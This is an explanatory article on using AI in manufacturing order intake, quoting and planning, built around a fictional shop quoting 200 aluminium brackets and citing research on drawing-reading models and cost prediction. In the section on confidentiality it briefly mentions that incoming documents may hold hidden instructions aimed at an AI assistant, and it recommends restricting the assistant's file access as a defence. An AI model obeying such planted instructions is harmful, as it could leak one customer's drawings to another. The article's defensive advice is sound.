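# AI in the Phases of Manufacturing: Order Intake, Work Preparation, Detailed Planning and Production

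## How an order moves through a factory

Much of the work in manufacturing happens before any machine starts. Somebody has to understand what the customer wants, price it, decide how to make it, buy the material and schedule time on the machines. Artificial intelligence (AI), a loose name for software that predicts, recognises, searches or writes in ways that used to need human judgement, is used at all of these steps, but the methods vary widely. A program that reads a customer's drawing works differently from one that puts jobs in order on a milling machine, and their mistakes cost different amounts and are discovered at different times.

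A customer sends a drawing to a fictional machine shop with 60 employees and asks for 200 aluminium brackets. Making them will cost the shop €2,000, or €10 each, and will take 9 hours of milling (cutting the metal with a rotating tool) and 7 hours of finishing. That is 2.7 minutes of milling and 2.1 minutes of finishing per bracket. Nobody in the shop knows these figures when the request arrives, but they are the true values against which we can compare every estimate that people or software make along the way.

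### The four phases

*AI in Manufacturing* (Abdelaal, 2024) divides the path of an order into order intake, work preparation, detailed planning and production, followed by quality assurance, delivery and maintenance.

Order intake begins when a customer sends a request, such as an email with a drawing or three-dimensional model, a quantity and perhaps a date. The shop checks that it understands the request, then decides whether it can make the part, what to charge and when it can deliver. It sends a quote, which becomes an order if the customer accepts. The part's shape is stored in a design file, and nearly everything else goes into the enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which holds orders, stock, purchasing and costs. The shop commits to a price before it has planned the work. If the estimator allows 6 hours for milling the brackets and the job takes 9, the extra 3 hours come out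 of the shop's profit.

During work preparation, the factory decides how to make the product in an accepted order. The technical half of this phase is process planning, which means choosing the operations, their sequence, the machines, the tools and the cutting values. The result is a routing, a list of the operations a part goes through, with the machine and planned time for each. A good routing for the brackets would show 9 hours on a milling machine, then 7 hours of finishing. A programmer also prepares the numerical control (NC) program that moves the machine tool, usually with software that works directly from the design file. The other half is getting materials, tools and capacity ready. Buyers order aluminium, someone checks that the right cutters are in stock, and a planner makes sure the shop has roughly enough free hours in the right weeks. Routings and purchase orders are normally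 stored in the ERP system, and NC programs in a separate file store.

In detailed planning, the brackets compete with every other order in the factory for machines and workers. A planner decides which job runs on which machine, when and with whom. Abdelaal also includes quality checks and any necessary machine maintenance in this schedule. The phase ends with the release, after which the shop floor may start. Larger companies often use a separate program for detailed planning. Petropoulos, Akkermans and colleagues (2025), in *Operations & Supply Chain Management*, describe how such programs draw data from the ERP system, compute a plan and pass the decisions back for execution. Many small shops use a spreadsheet or a whiteboard instead. AI can't use a plan on a whiteboard until someone enters it into a computer.

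In production, people and machines cut, move, assemble and monitor the parts. The decisions are small and quick, such as whether a cutter has worn out, whether a hole is still within tolerance, and whether to stop. The central software is the MES (manufacturing execution system), which tracks and directs work on the shop floor. This phase produces the finished brackets and a record of the actual times, quantities and scrap. If the record shows that milling took 9 hours but the routing still lists 6, the next estimate for a similar bracket will start from the wrong number, and so will any AI that learns from the routing.

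Maintenance, the last of Abdelaal's phases, means looking after the delivered product and should not be confused with servicing the factory's own machines.

Companies and textbooks draw the borders between phases differently. Abdelaal mentions scheduling under both work preparation and detailed planning. A workable division is that work preparation checks whether there is enough capacity and detailed planning assigns exact times. *Konzeptionierung eines digitalen Mitarbeiterassistenzsystems* sets out the wider, classical German understanding of work preparation, which covers what to make, how, with which equipment, how many, when, where and by whom, and so includes most of detailed planning. *Produktionsplanung und -steuerung (PPS)* (Meudt, Wonnemann and Metternich, 2017) compared twenty schemes for production planning and control published between 1970 and 2014 and found no consensus on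 the sequence of steps. For example, the early schemes counted the release of an order as control, while two well-known models from the 1990s onwards, built to connect business and engineering software, counted it as planning.

*The SCOR Digital Standard (SCOR DS)* from ASCM, a professional association for supply chain management, divides the chain differently again. Its processes are Plan, Order, Source, Transform, Fulfill and Return, with Orchestrate above them, and it places production scheduling under Transform, together with production itself. Because these schemes differ, an offer of "AI for work preparation" is almost meaningless until the vendor names the decision the software will make.

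### How current the data are

ERP systems grew out of material requirements planning, a calculation that breaks a production plan for finished goods down into plans for their components. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, the original calculation assumed unlimited machine capacity, a later version added capacity limits, and further expansion added the remaining business functions. An ERP system therefore tends to be better for checking whether there is enough aluminium than whether a milling machine is free on Tuesday morning.

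The international standard ISA-95 sorts factory software by the speed at which it works. According to *4.2.3 ISA-95* from the OPC Foundation, an industry body for data exchange between machines, the ERP level works in time frames of months, weeks and days. The level below it, which includes the MES and detailed scheduling, works in time frames from days down to seconds, and automatic machine control responds in fractions of a second. "Real time" therefore means a few seconds after an event on the shop-floor level, but can mean a few hours after the end of a shift on the ERP level. A scheduling program that gets its data only from the ERP system may keep assigning jobs to a machine for hours after it breaks down.

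The same speeds limit where each kind of AI can be used. A program that takes ten seconds to answer is fast enough to draft a quote but too slow to correct a cutting tool during a cut.

### Which phase is hardest

The bracket shop makes to order. Garn and Aitken (2015), in *Splitting hybrid Make-To-Order and Make-To-Stock demand profiles*, define a make-to-order product as one that the company manufactures after receiving a sales order, and a make-to-stock product as one that it manufactures for anticipated demand, usually from a forecast. The customer order decoupling point is where work stops being based on forecasts and starts being based on actual orders. Petropoulos and colleagues list five positions for it. The customer may take a finished product off the shelf, or the company may assemble the product from stocked components, make it from stocked raw material, buy the material for each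 order, or start engineering and purchasing only when the order arrives.

For a shop like the one with the brackets, the early phases are the hard ones. It has to estimate the cost of a part it has never made and write a new routing for each unfamiliar drawing. Detailed planning is not easy either, because jobs go through the machines in different sequences (such a factory is known as a job shop) and the bottleneck changes with the mix of work.

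A company that sells the same bracket from a catalogue has hardly any of these problems, because the price and routing are already set. Its main difficulty is deciding how many brackets to make before customers order them. Forecasting and stock planning during work preparation therefore matter most, along with detailed planning where several products share a line.

Continuous process plants produce chemicals or fuels, measured in litres or tonnes. Some stop for major maintenance only once in several years, and their few staff mostly do monitoring and repairs. The equipment largely determines how the product is made, so each order needs little work preparation. Production is the hard phase, because a process that drifts for an hour can spoil a lot of material. A plant that makes several products must also plan their sequence, because the cost of switching often depends on which product ran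 before.

Real plants mix the types. Garn and Aitken studied a food manufacturer that made some items to stock and others to order. *Coupling-Aware Sales and Operations Planning with Forced Co-Production in Polymer Production Plants* (2026) covers a polymer producer that makes to order but still ends up with goods nobody has requested. The paper's rule limits production of each grade to current demand, or to the smallest batch the equipment can run if that is larger, but it cannot apply to output that the plant's linked processes force it to make. A good result in one kind of plant is weak evidence for another, because software that solves one plant's problem, such as an unstable chemical reactor, does not solve a different problem elsewhere, such as losing money on quotes.

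### The kinds of AI

The simplest kind of AI is prediction from past data. Someone collects old cases with known answers, such as 500 finished jobs with their material, quantity, size and actual milling hours. A training program then adjusts the numbers inside a formula until its outputs come close to the known answers. Given the bracket's details, the formula then estimates its milling time, ideally at close to 9 hours. This assumes that new jobs resemble old ones and that the records are correct. *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026) calls data quality one of the most critical challenges and adds that models trained on one machine, line or factory often perform poorly on another.

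Image recognition applies the same procedure to pictures. The inputs are the brightness values of a photograph, the known answers are labels such as "scratched" or "good", and the formula is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers. The network usually returns a score, and a person has to choose the score at which the line rejects a part.

Search and optimisation needs no past cases for training. An engineer writes down the decisions to make, the rules that every valid plan must obey and a quantity to minimise, such as total lateness, and an algorithm looks for the plan with the lowest value. Trying every plan quickly becomes impractical, because ten jobs on one machine can run in 3,628,800 different orders, and twenty jobs in about 2.4 quintillion. Mixed-integer programming, a standard mathematical method, rules out whole groups of plans by calculation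 and can prove that no better plan exists. When the problem is too large for that, planners use heuristics, procedures that find a decent plan quickly but can't prove it is the best. Even a proven optimum holds only for the numbers entered. If the routing lists 6 hours of milling and the work actually takes a different time, the plan may not be the best one for the real factory.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, normally in a simulation because the errors would be too expensive in a real shop. The program picks an action, such as which job to run next on a free machine. The simulation returns a number called the reward, perhaps minus one for every hour an order is late. Over thousands of rounds, training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing the next action in any situation. This suits a shop where new orders arrive all day and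 a fixed schedule is out of date within hours. However, the policy depends on what the simulation includes. If simulated tools never break, the policy will not have been trained to handle broken ones.

A language model is a large neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue a text plausibly. It can extract the quantity and material from a customer's email, summarise a machine manual or write an NC program. Its errors look like its correct answers, so they are hard to spot by reading.

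An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task. For the brackets, it might look up the aluminium stock in the ERP system, request a supplier's price and fill in the quote. Some agents span several phases. Factories have used software agents for decades, but the older ones followed fixed rules or optimised a set goal, and often negotiated with one another under a set protocol. Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, reviewed 88 publications on the newer agents and compared them with an earlier review of the older ones. Interaction with people was 37 percentage points more common among the newer agents, and negotiation was 39 points less common. Three quarters of the newer systems were prototypes or in early validation, and only 9.1% came with deployment-oriented evidence. Invented content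 and unstable output were among the most often reported limitations. According to *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), general-purpose agents cannot simply be transferred to a factory unchanged because of its changing environment, complex physical constraints and strict demands on reliability.

### Advising, deciding and acting

How much harm an AI error can do depends heavily on how the output is used, because that affects the chance of catching the error. Suppose the software underestimates the milling time for the brackets at 6 hours. If it only advises, the estimator sees the figure next to the drawing, finds it low and enters 9. If it decides subject to approval, it prepares the whole quote using that figure and a person clicks to confirm. If it acts, it sends the quote to the customer before anyone has checked it.

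One product can work in all three ways. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype for directing mine operations, in which the operator can choose suggestion, approval or automatic action separately for each agent and each class of situation. Automatic action is limited to a set of reversible steps that people have authorised in advance, and anything irreversible or critical to safety goes to a human dispatcher. Reversibility is a good test for a factory too. A planner can undo a change in the job sequence until the machine starts, but cannot restore metal once it has been cut from a bracket. The prototype's protection depends on its settings, however. The independent layer of safety rules exists only in the reference design, so a wrong setting would remove the protection. Other products are worth checking for the same weakness.

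*The Integrator Advantage* (2026) recommends that small and medium-sized companies make agents that use tools under human approval their core target for work of medium complexity, and advises most of them against starting with full autonomy. This is sensible, but it depends on people actually checking what they approve. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades agents by the role left to the user, lists as an open problem how to prevent users from losing interest and giving meaningless approvals. An estimator who confirms eighty quotes a day and has found no errors for a month will probably stop reading them. The software would then be acting without effective review, even though approval is still formally required. A company can easily test for this by adding a quote with a known error to the queue and seeing whether anyone stops it.

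## Reading the customer's request and checking that it can be made

The request for 200 brackets reaches the shop as a two-line email with a drawing attached. Before the shop can price it, someone has to recognise the email as a request for a quote, extract the quantity, material and date, read the drawing, list what is missing, check the requirements against the shop's machines and ask the customer about anything still unclear. Reading the drawing is the hardest of these steps, and researchers have measured it most closely.

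### The email

A shop's inbox mixes requests with invoices, complaints, advertising and changes to current orders. A language model can sort these messages if the staff write a short description of each category. If the model files a request under advertising, the request gets no answer, and the only sign of the error is that the customer calls to complain or buys elsewhere. Somebody should therefore check the folders that nobody normally reads, perhaps once a week.

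The same model can fill in a form with the quantity, material and date. "200 off in 6082, wk 14" means 200 pieces in a common aluminium alloy, with a date in early April. Harder cases include "200 left and 200 right", which means 400 parts in two mirror-image versions, and "same material as last time", which can't be understood without the previous order. It helps if the software copies the customer's own words next to each entry and leaves the entry blank when there are none, so that someone asks about the missing detail before a plausible guess ends up in the quote.

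### What a drawing contains

An engineering drawing shows the part from several sides, surrounded by annotations. A dimension is a size or distance, such as the diameter of a hole. No machine produces a dimension exactly, so the drawing also gives a tolerance, the deviation the customer will accept. For example, "8X Ø6.5±0.1" means eight holes with diameters between 6.4 and 6.6 millimetres. A note or table gives the general tolerance, which applies to every dimension without its own. The title block, usually in the bottom right corner, contains details such as the part's name, the designer and the date.

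Eight holes can all have the right diameter and still not line up with the screws. Designers control shape and position with geometric dimensioning and tolerancing (GD&T), a standard set of symbols. Each annotation is a small frame containing, in order, a symbol for the property, the permitted deviation and often letters for the datums, the surfaces or axes to measure from. A crossed circle followed by Ø0.2, A, B and C means that the centre line of the hole must stay inside an imaginary cylinder 0.2 mm in diameter, located exactly from datums A, B and C. A parallelogram stands for flatness, two slanted strokes for parallelism and an upside-down T for perpendicularity.

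Drawings also specify threads, surface roughness and, in free text, treatments such as "anodise after machining". One character can change the job, since a shop can mill to ±0.5 mm on almost any machine but needs more care and time for ±0.05 mm.

### Transcribing the annotations

Ordinary text recognition struggles with drawings because the text runs in several directions and mixes with symbols and lines. In *From Drawings to Decisions*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the task into two stages. They collected 1,367 mechanical drawings and marked the annotations by hand with rectangles tilted to fit the text. They used these drawings to train a detector, a neural network that returns the position, angle and type of every annotation it finds. The detector distinguishes nine types and found 11,469 annotations, about eight per drawing.

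The software then cuts out each annotation as a small picture, and a second model, Donut, transcribes it into labelled fields, such as quantity 8, diameter 6.5 and deviation 0.1. Donut is small, with about 143 million adjustable numbers. The researchers fine-tuned it, meaning they continued training an existing model on their own pictures and correct transcriptions.

They tested it on a tenth of the pictures. Of the fields that Donut produced, 88.5% were correct (the precision), and it found 99.2% of the fields it should have found (the recall). The paper also reports a hallucination rate of 11.5%, which is 100% minus the precision. This rate counts a diameter of 6.5 misread as 8.5 as well as a requirement that appears nowhere on the drawing, so a buyer can't use it to judge how often the model makes things up. The recall also overstates how well the whole system performs, because the test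 used pictures that the detector had already cut out, and annotations that the detector overlooked do not count as missed.

The precision differed greatly between types of annotation. The last column of the table adds what an error could do to a quote.

| Annotation | Correct share of Donut's output | Possible effect of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Surface roughness | 100% | A finishing step too many or too few |
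| GD&T | 93.3% | Wrong machine or inspection method |
| Radii | 89.1% | Wrong cutter |
| Dimensions | 86.4% | Wrong size or tolerance |
| Threads | 83.3% | Wrong tool, screws that don't fit |
| Notes | 68.1% | A treatment missed or invented |
| Material | 66.7% | Wrong metal price and cutting time |
| Title block | 52.2% | Wrong part or version |
| General tolerance | 50.0% | Wrong tolerance on many dimensions at once |

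The results for rare types, such as materials and general tolerances, rest on few examples and are unstable. *Automated Parsing of Engineering Drawings for Structured Information Extraction* (Khan, Yong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the system, in which 80% of the material output was false. In the later version, that share fell to 33.3%, but the false share for title blocks rose from 27.1% to 47.8%. Both versions read geometric tolerances well and free text much less well.

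*A Multi-Stage Hybrid Framework for Automated Interpretation of Multi-View Engineering Drawings* (Khan, Yong and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage system that first separates the views from the title block and notes, then uses one model for numbers and symbols and another for text. The paper attributes its weak results on text to the lack of fine-tuning for the text model. However, its scores for each type of annotation match, to three decimal places, those in *From Drawings to Decisions*, which describes a single model fine-tuned on all nine types. The newer paper therefore does not independently confirm the earlier results, and the cause of the weak text results remains unclear.

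### Understanding the whole drawing

Even a perfect transcription does not show which hole the 6.5 belongs to. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of understanding with 377 questions about 107 complete drawings from mechanical engineering, architecture and transportation. Annotators with engineering backgrounds chose questions that require combining several pieces of information, and an answer counted as correct only if all its essential parts were right. Eleven general-purpose models answered every question in three separate runs. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 58.81% on the mechanical drawings. The questions are deliberately hard, so this score does not measure how often a model reads a single dimension correctly.

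The researchers also sorted a sample of the errors by the stage at which the model went wrong. Misreadings of a number, symbol or shape made up 12.1%, so better character recognition alone would have prevented few of the errors. In 17.2%, the model attached the information to the wrong object. In the largest group, 47.3%, it identified the right objects but related them incorrectly, for example by matching a feature in one view to the wrong feature in another. The remaining 23.4% occurred when the model combined the evidence or calculated.

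One remedy is to send the model four overlapping sections of the drawing along with the full sheet, which still takes only one request. This raised the average score of four models across the three fields from 36.38% to 49.34%. A more elaborate method, in which the model first located the relevant area and then reread it, lowered the score on mechanical drawings from 44.12% to 36.47%, perhaps because a wrong first guess misdirects the second reading.

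Specialised training also helps. In *MechVQA*, Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,281 mechanical drawings with 20,778 questions and trained a model with 4 billion parameters on most of them. Its score on the test questions rose from 60.23 to 84.85. That was 5.94 points above the best general model tested, the openly available GLM-4.6V, and 7.57 points above the best closed commercial model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The comparison favoured the small model because its training drawings came from the same textbooks, handbooks and design platforms as the test drawings. The answer key for many questions was also a majority vote among strong AI models. The trained model would probably score lower on old scans or drawings that follow a customer's own drafting habits.

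Neither benchmark includes the GPT-6 models, which are much better at reading drawings. In *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 72.2% of 1,800 questions about single sheets of bridge and tunnel drawings, and GPT-6 Astra answered 93.3%. The questions were multiple choice, but a random guess had only a 1 in 56 chance of being right. The sheets were clean digital plots of civil engineering drawings, so the result does not carry over directly to a scanned drawing of a bracket. Still, a 21-point gain on the same questions suggests that the 58.81% score understates what current models can do with mechanical drawings.

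Customers often send a three-dimensional model with the drawing, and the two may differ because someone updated only one. General AI models have been poor at noticing this. *Blueprint2CAD* (Valverde, Xie-Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them by showing them a line drawing and a shaded image, usually from a different angle, and asking whether both showed the same part. The models were right in 52% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking them to reason step by step did not significantly improve their results. The six did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

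Software that uses the exact geometry in the design file has an easier task. *Context-Aware Mapping of 2D Drawing Annotations to 3D CAD Features* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) links each annotation on a drawing to a feature of the 3D model. A bare "10" could be the diameter of a hole, the width of a slot or a depth, so fixed rules first compare types and sizes, and a language model then chooses among the remaining candidates. Unresolved cases go to a person. On 20 real parts, 83.67% of the links were correct and the system found 90.46% of the true ones. Only one of the 101 links involved a geometric tolerance, so the test provides little evidence about those symbols. Unmatched annotations may be the most useful output for quoting. If the drawing seems to call for a 10 mm hole and the model has none, either the software has misread something or the customer's drawing and model don't match.

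### Which readings a person should check

Suppose that the bracket drawing has 40 annotations, that the software reads each one correctly 98% of the time, and that the errors are independent. The chance that the whole drawing is right is 0.98 multiplied by itself 40 times:

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

More than half of such drawings would contain at least one error. At 99.9% per annotation, the chance of a fully correct drawing rises to 96%. Real errors tend to cluster, because a bad scan spoils many annotations at once. At the same average accuracy, clustering would leave more drawings fully correct and put more errors in each of the others.

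A field is worth checking if the chance of an error times the loss it would cause exceeds the cost of the check. If the estimator's time costs €60 an hour, a 15-second check costs €0.25. Suppose a misread general tolerance would leave €200 of work out of the price. At a 2% chance of error, the expected loss is €4, sixteen times the cost of the check. Reading an outer length of 80 mm as 82 mm might change the material cost by only €2. At the same chance of error, the expected loss is €0.04, which is too little to justify the check at this stage.

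The fields to check before sending a quote are therefore the ones that can noticeably change the price or rule the job out: quantity, material, general tolerance, the tightest individual tolerances, surface finish, and notes about treatments. The version number also needs checking, because an outdated drawing makes every other reading unreliable. Donut read several of these fields badly. If eight of the 40 annotations fall into this group, checking them takes two minutes, and without that check about 15% of quotes would rest on at least one wrong reading.

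Someone has to check the other 32 before the first cut, but that can wait until the customer accepts. At that stage, a wrong length can spoil the whole batch, and 2% of €2,000 is €40.

The estimator should start from the drawing, because a list of extracted values can't show what the software missed. Khan and colleagues built a screen that draws a coloured box around each annotation the software has found, so any number without a box is one it missed. The boxes also help the estimator catch requirements the software has invented. If it adds anodising to the brackets, there should be a box around the place on the drawing where anodising is specified. If there isn't, the estimator can strike the entry.

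If ±0.05 is misread as ±0.5, the quote is too low, and the shop may not find out until the customer measures the parts and sends them back. The opposite error makes the quote too high, so the customer buys elsewhere and the shop doesn't notice the mistake. The shop can catch this second kind of error only by rereading the drawings for some lost quotes by hand each month.

### Finding gaps and comparing the demands with the machines

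For most gaps, a fixed checklist is enough. If the material, quantity, date or general tolerance is blank, the program adds a question for the customer. A missing dimension is harder to notice, because someone has to see, for example, that the drawing never fixes the position of a hole. Part of *MechVQA* tests this with drawings that experts edited, removing necessary dimensions from some and putting wrong sizes or symbols into others. On the group of questions that includes these drawings, the specialised model of Kou and colleagues scored 86.94%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 78.37%. A reading error can also create a false gap. If the software overlooks the general tolerance, it reports the tolerance as missing and asks the customer for information that is already on the drawing.

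The shop then has to decide whether it can make the part with its own machines or with a supplier's help. This is a narrower question than manufacturability, which *From Concept to Manufacturing* (2023), an early test of a language model on engineering tasks, describes as the relative ease with which a part can be manufactured. Once the drawing's information is in labelled fields, an ordinary program can answer much of the shop's question using a table that lists, for each machine, the largest part it can hold, the materials it can cut and the tightest tolerance it reliably achieves.

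Khan and colleagues give examples of such rules. A surface roughness below 0.4 micrometres calls for fine turning or grinding, and a hole with a tight diameter tolerance needs a finishing operation after drilling. The full choice of operations belongs to work preparation, but a shop without a grinding machine will want to apply the first rule before it quotes. They also list conditions the rules depend on, including a known material, a database of the available tools and a correct reading of every relevant annotation. If the reading misses a tolerance, the program can't check whether the shop can meet it.

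Suppose the bracket drawing specifies a flatness of 0.02 mm and the shop's best milling machine reliably achieves 0.05 mm. The program should report this conflict with both numbers and leave the decision to the estimator. The shop might decline, send the brackets to a grinding company or ask the customer whether 0.05 mm is enough. Customers sometimes agree, because designers copy tolerances from older drawings without needing them. If the program rejected the request automatically, the customer would not have that chance, and the program's mistakes would go unnoticed because nobody looks again at an order that the shop refused.

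### Keeping drawings confidential

Many customers send drawings under a non-disclosure agreement. An employee who pastes one into a public chatbot passes a copy to another company, which may breach the agreement even if nobody there looks at it. The shop's systems don't record the leak, so the shop will probably learn of it only if the customer reports it.

Khan and colleagues list privacy, cost and limits on fine-tuning as drawbacks of proprietary models. A small model like Donut can run on the shop's own computer. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned the model for numbers in their three-stage system on a single consumer graphics card.

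But keeping the work in-house can reduce accuracy. GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3% on the single-sheet questions, while the best of the four open models that Zheng and colleagues tested reached 60.4%. A company could in principle run these open models itself. A shop that wants the stronger model needs a contract that forbids the provider to keep the drawings or train on them. It also needs the customer's consent if their agreement requires it.

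Drawings can also leak from one customer to another. An assistant that searches all past quotes while drafting a reply may include details of a competitor's part. Restricting its access to the current customer's files prevents this and limits the damage if an incoming document contains hidden instructions for the AI.

### Asking the customer

The last step is to send the customer the open questions. A language model can draft them well, and the risk is small if a person reads the message before it goes out. A chatbot on the shop's website answers without this review. It might assure a customer that the shop can hold a tolerance of 0.02 mm and deliver by Friday when nobody has confirmed either.

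In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. A passenger had asked about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but a page linked in the same answer ruled out applications after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the website, that the company was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

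The tribunal based its ruling on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on and loses money by. It did not find that the chatbot had concluded a contract, or decide whether a chatbot could. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) treats the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Business Law Today notes that the ruling is not a court decision but considers it a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. In a message to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis.

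The bracket shop's position would differ from Air Canada's because its customers are businesses, whereas the tribunal derived the airline's duty of care from its relationship with a consumer. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never submitted, so a company with clear terms of sale might do better. Courts in another country might also decide differently. Even so, a shop would gain little from going to court over a promise that its chatbot didn't need to make.

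The safer design is a chatbot that collects the drawing, quantity and date and asks for whatever is missing. Feasibility, price and delivery date should appear only in a quote that a person has released. Staff can test this before launch by asking for a firm delivery date in fifty different ways and counting how often the chatbot promises one. The shop should also store every conversation so that it doesn't have to rely on the customer's record, such as Moffatt's screenshot of the chatbot's answer.

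## Setting the price and the delivery date

Once the customer has answered the open questions, the shop has to quote a price and a delivery date, and the customer will hold it to both.

### The usual calculation

An estimator adds up the material, the setup and the working time. The hourly rate for working time covers the worker, the machine and a share of the overhead, meaning costs such as rent and office salaries that no single order causes. For the 200 brackets, a correct calculation would look like this:

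| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | | €480 |
| Setting up the machines | | €200 |
| Milling | 9 hours at €100 | €900 |
| Finishing | 7 hours at €60 | €420 |
| Total | | €2,000 |

A 10% margin brings the price to €2,200, or €11 per bracket. Setup costs the same for any quantity, so 20 brackets would cost the shop €380, or €19 each before the margin.

The estimator can look up the price of aluminium but has to guess the hours. If the estimator allows 6 hours for milling, the estimated cost is €1,700 and the price is €1,870. If milling takes longer and the actual cost is €2,000, the shop loses €130. The hourly rate also depends on a forecast of how many machine hours the shop will sell. To cover a machine that costs €150,000 a year, the shop has to charge €100 an hour if it sells 1,500 hours, and €125 if it sells only 1,200.

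### Learning costs from past jobs

In *Machine Learning-Based Manufacturing Cost Prediction from 2D Engineering Drawings via Geometric Features*, Arıkan, Özönder and colleagues (2025) estimate a part's cost directly from its drawing, without planning the operations. Their main reason is speed, as car parts suppliers aim to quote within 48 hours but many quotes take more than a week. They used 13,684 drawings of steering and suspension parts in 24 product groups, each with a recorded unit cost between €0.50 and €50. The drawings were design files, so a program could read the exact lengths, radii, tolerances and materials without the recognition errors that scans cause. The program reduced each drawing to about 200 numbers, such as the longest dimension and the average angle of the arcs.

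The researchers then trained boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a part's largest diameter exceeds 20 mm, and each path through it ends at the average cost of the training parts with the same answers. A single tree gives only a rough estimate, so boosting adds hundreds more and trains each on the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree predicts €8 for a part that cost €10, later trees add most of the missing €2.

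Each product group had its own models. On drawings not used for training, their predictions were off by an average of about 10% of the true value (the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE). The error ranged from 3.91% to 18.51%, depending on the product group and the algorithm. The lowest figure is uncertain because it was measured on only about 14 drawings, from a group of 91. The highest partly reflects the choice of algorithm, since a different one reduced the error to 13.91%.

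In one group, the number of ellipses on the drawing had the largest influence on the estimate. Arıkan and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the shapes. However, an ellipse also appears whenever a drafter shows a round feature at an angle, so drawing the same part from different views might change the estimate. A buyer can test for this by having someone redraw a few known parts from other views.

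In *CAD-feature enhanced machine learning for manufacturing effort estimation*, Ballegeer, Van Camp and colleagues (2026) got much larger errors when predicting how long it takes to bend a sheet-metal part. They used 503 parts from one factory, with times measured on the shop floor. Their neural network treats each surface of the 3D model as a point in a network and passes information between neighbouring surfaces. A rule-based program also labels the bends, holes and flanges. These labels cut one model's error from 56.33% to 43.86% and another's from 51.14% to 44.53%. Guessing the average time for every part gave an error of 106.65%.

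### Why one error is 10% and the other 44%

The amount of data can't fully explain the differences in accuracy. In the car parts study, a group of 34 drawings had an error of 3.93%, while the lowest error for the largest group, with 1,707 drawings, was 12.02%. The small group's test covered only about five parts, so its low error could be luck. Still, Arıkan and colleagues also conclude that group size alone did not determine accuracy, and suggest that consistent shapes and costs within a group matter more.

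The similarity of the parts probably explains more. Each car parts model only had to distinguish one tie rod from another, while the sheet-metal models had to cover parts with 1 to 30 bends and times from 3 to 430 seconds. Small misses on short jobs also produce large percentage errors, since predicting 6 seconds for a 3-second part is a 100% error. The better of the two sheet-metal models was off by 20.4 seconds on average, compared with 36.8 seconds for guessing the mean. Arıkan and colleagues report no such baseline. If most parts in a group cost nearly the same, guessing the group's average might also give an error close to 10%.

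The two studies also predicted different quantities. Bending time measured on the shop floor depends on the operator and the setup, neither of which appears in the design file. Ballegeer and colleagues call this an irreducible source of noise. The cost of a car part includes material, which is easier to predict from size, and several operations whose errors partly cancel out. The car-part paper describes its target as manufacturing cost from production records but elsewhere mentions learning from historical sales prices, so it is unclear how much of the cost was measured. If a formula set those prices, the model mainly had to learn that formula.

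The two percentages therefore cannot be compared directly. A 44% error in the milling time of the brackets would amount to about €400, or 20% of the total cost. The useful test for a shop is to train the model on its own older jobs, predict the most recent hundred, and compare the errors with those of the estimator and of a simple rule such as price per kilogram.

### Old prices and unfamiliar parts

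A model trained on past costs bases its estimates on past prices. If the price of aluminium has since risen by 30%, the brackets cost €144 more, which is most of a €200 margin. Arıkan and colleagues adjusted old costs for inflation and recommend retraining the model regularly, but a general inflation rate does not track the price of one metal. It is safer to have the model predict hours and kilograms, which stay accurate for longer, and multiply them by current hourly rates and material prices. The model should be trained on the hours recorded for finished jobs, not hours from old quotes.

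Unit cost also depends on batch size, which the car parts study did not include because it took its inputs from the drawings alone. That may be acceptable for a supplier with steady volumes, but a job shop using such a model would get the same unit cost for 20 brackets as for 200.

Unfamiliar parts are a greater danger because the model returns a number for any drawing. Decision trees average the costs of the parts they were trained on, so they can't extend a trend far beyond those parts. A bracket twice as large as any in the records would get roughly the cost of the largest known one. The models of Arıkan and colleagues underestimated the expensive parts, which the paper attributes to their variety or their small number in the data. One of the models' inputs measures how far the shapes on a drawing depart from the average of the product group, and it could serve as a warning. Above a chosen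 limit, the software should withhold its estimate and show the estimator the most similar past jobs.

### The winner's curse

Even estimates that are right on average can lose money when several shops compete. Suppose that three shops quote for the brackets and that the job would cost each of them €2,000. Their estimates have a standard error of 10%, so about two thirds fall between €1,800 and €2,200. Each shop adds 10%, and the customer takes the lowest price. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest of three estimates is on average 0.846 standard errors below the true cost:

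€2,000 − 0.846 × €200 ≈ €1,831

€1,831 × 1.10 ≈ €2,014

The winner can expect to earn €14 and not €200, because the shop that wins is usually the one that underestimated the most. The effect grows with the number of competitors:

| Shops quoting | Expected winning price | Expected margin | Markup that would yield €200 if all used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €2,200 | €200 | 10% |
| 2 | €2,076 | €76 | 17% |
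| 3 | €2,014 | €14 | 20% |
| 5 | €1,944 | −€56 | 24% |
| 10 | €1,861 | −€139 | 30% |

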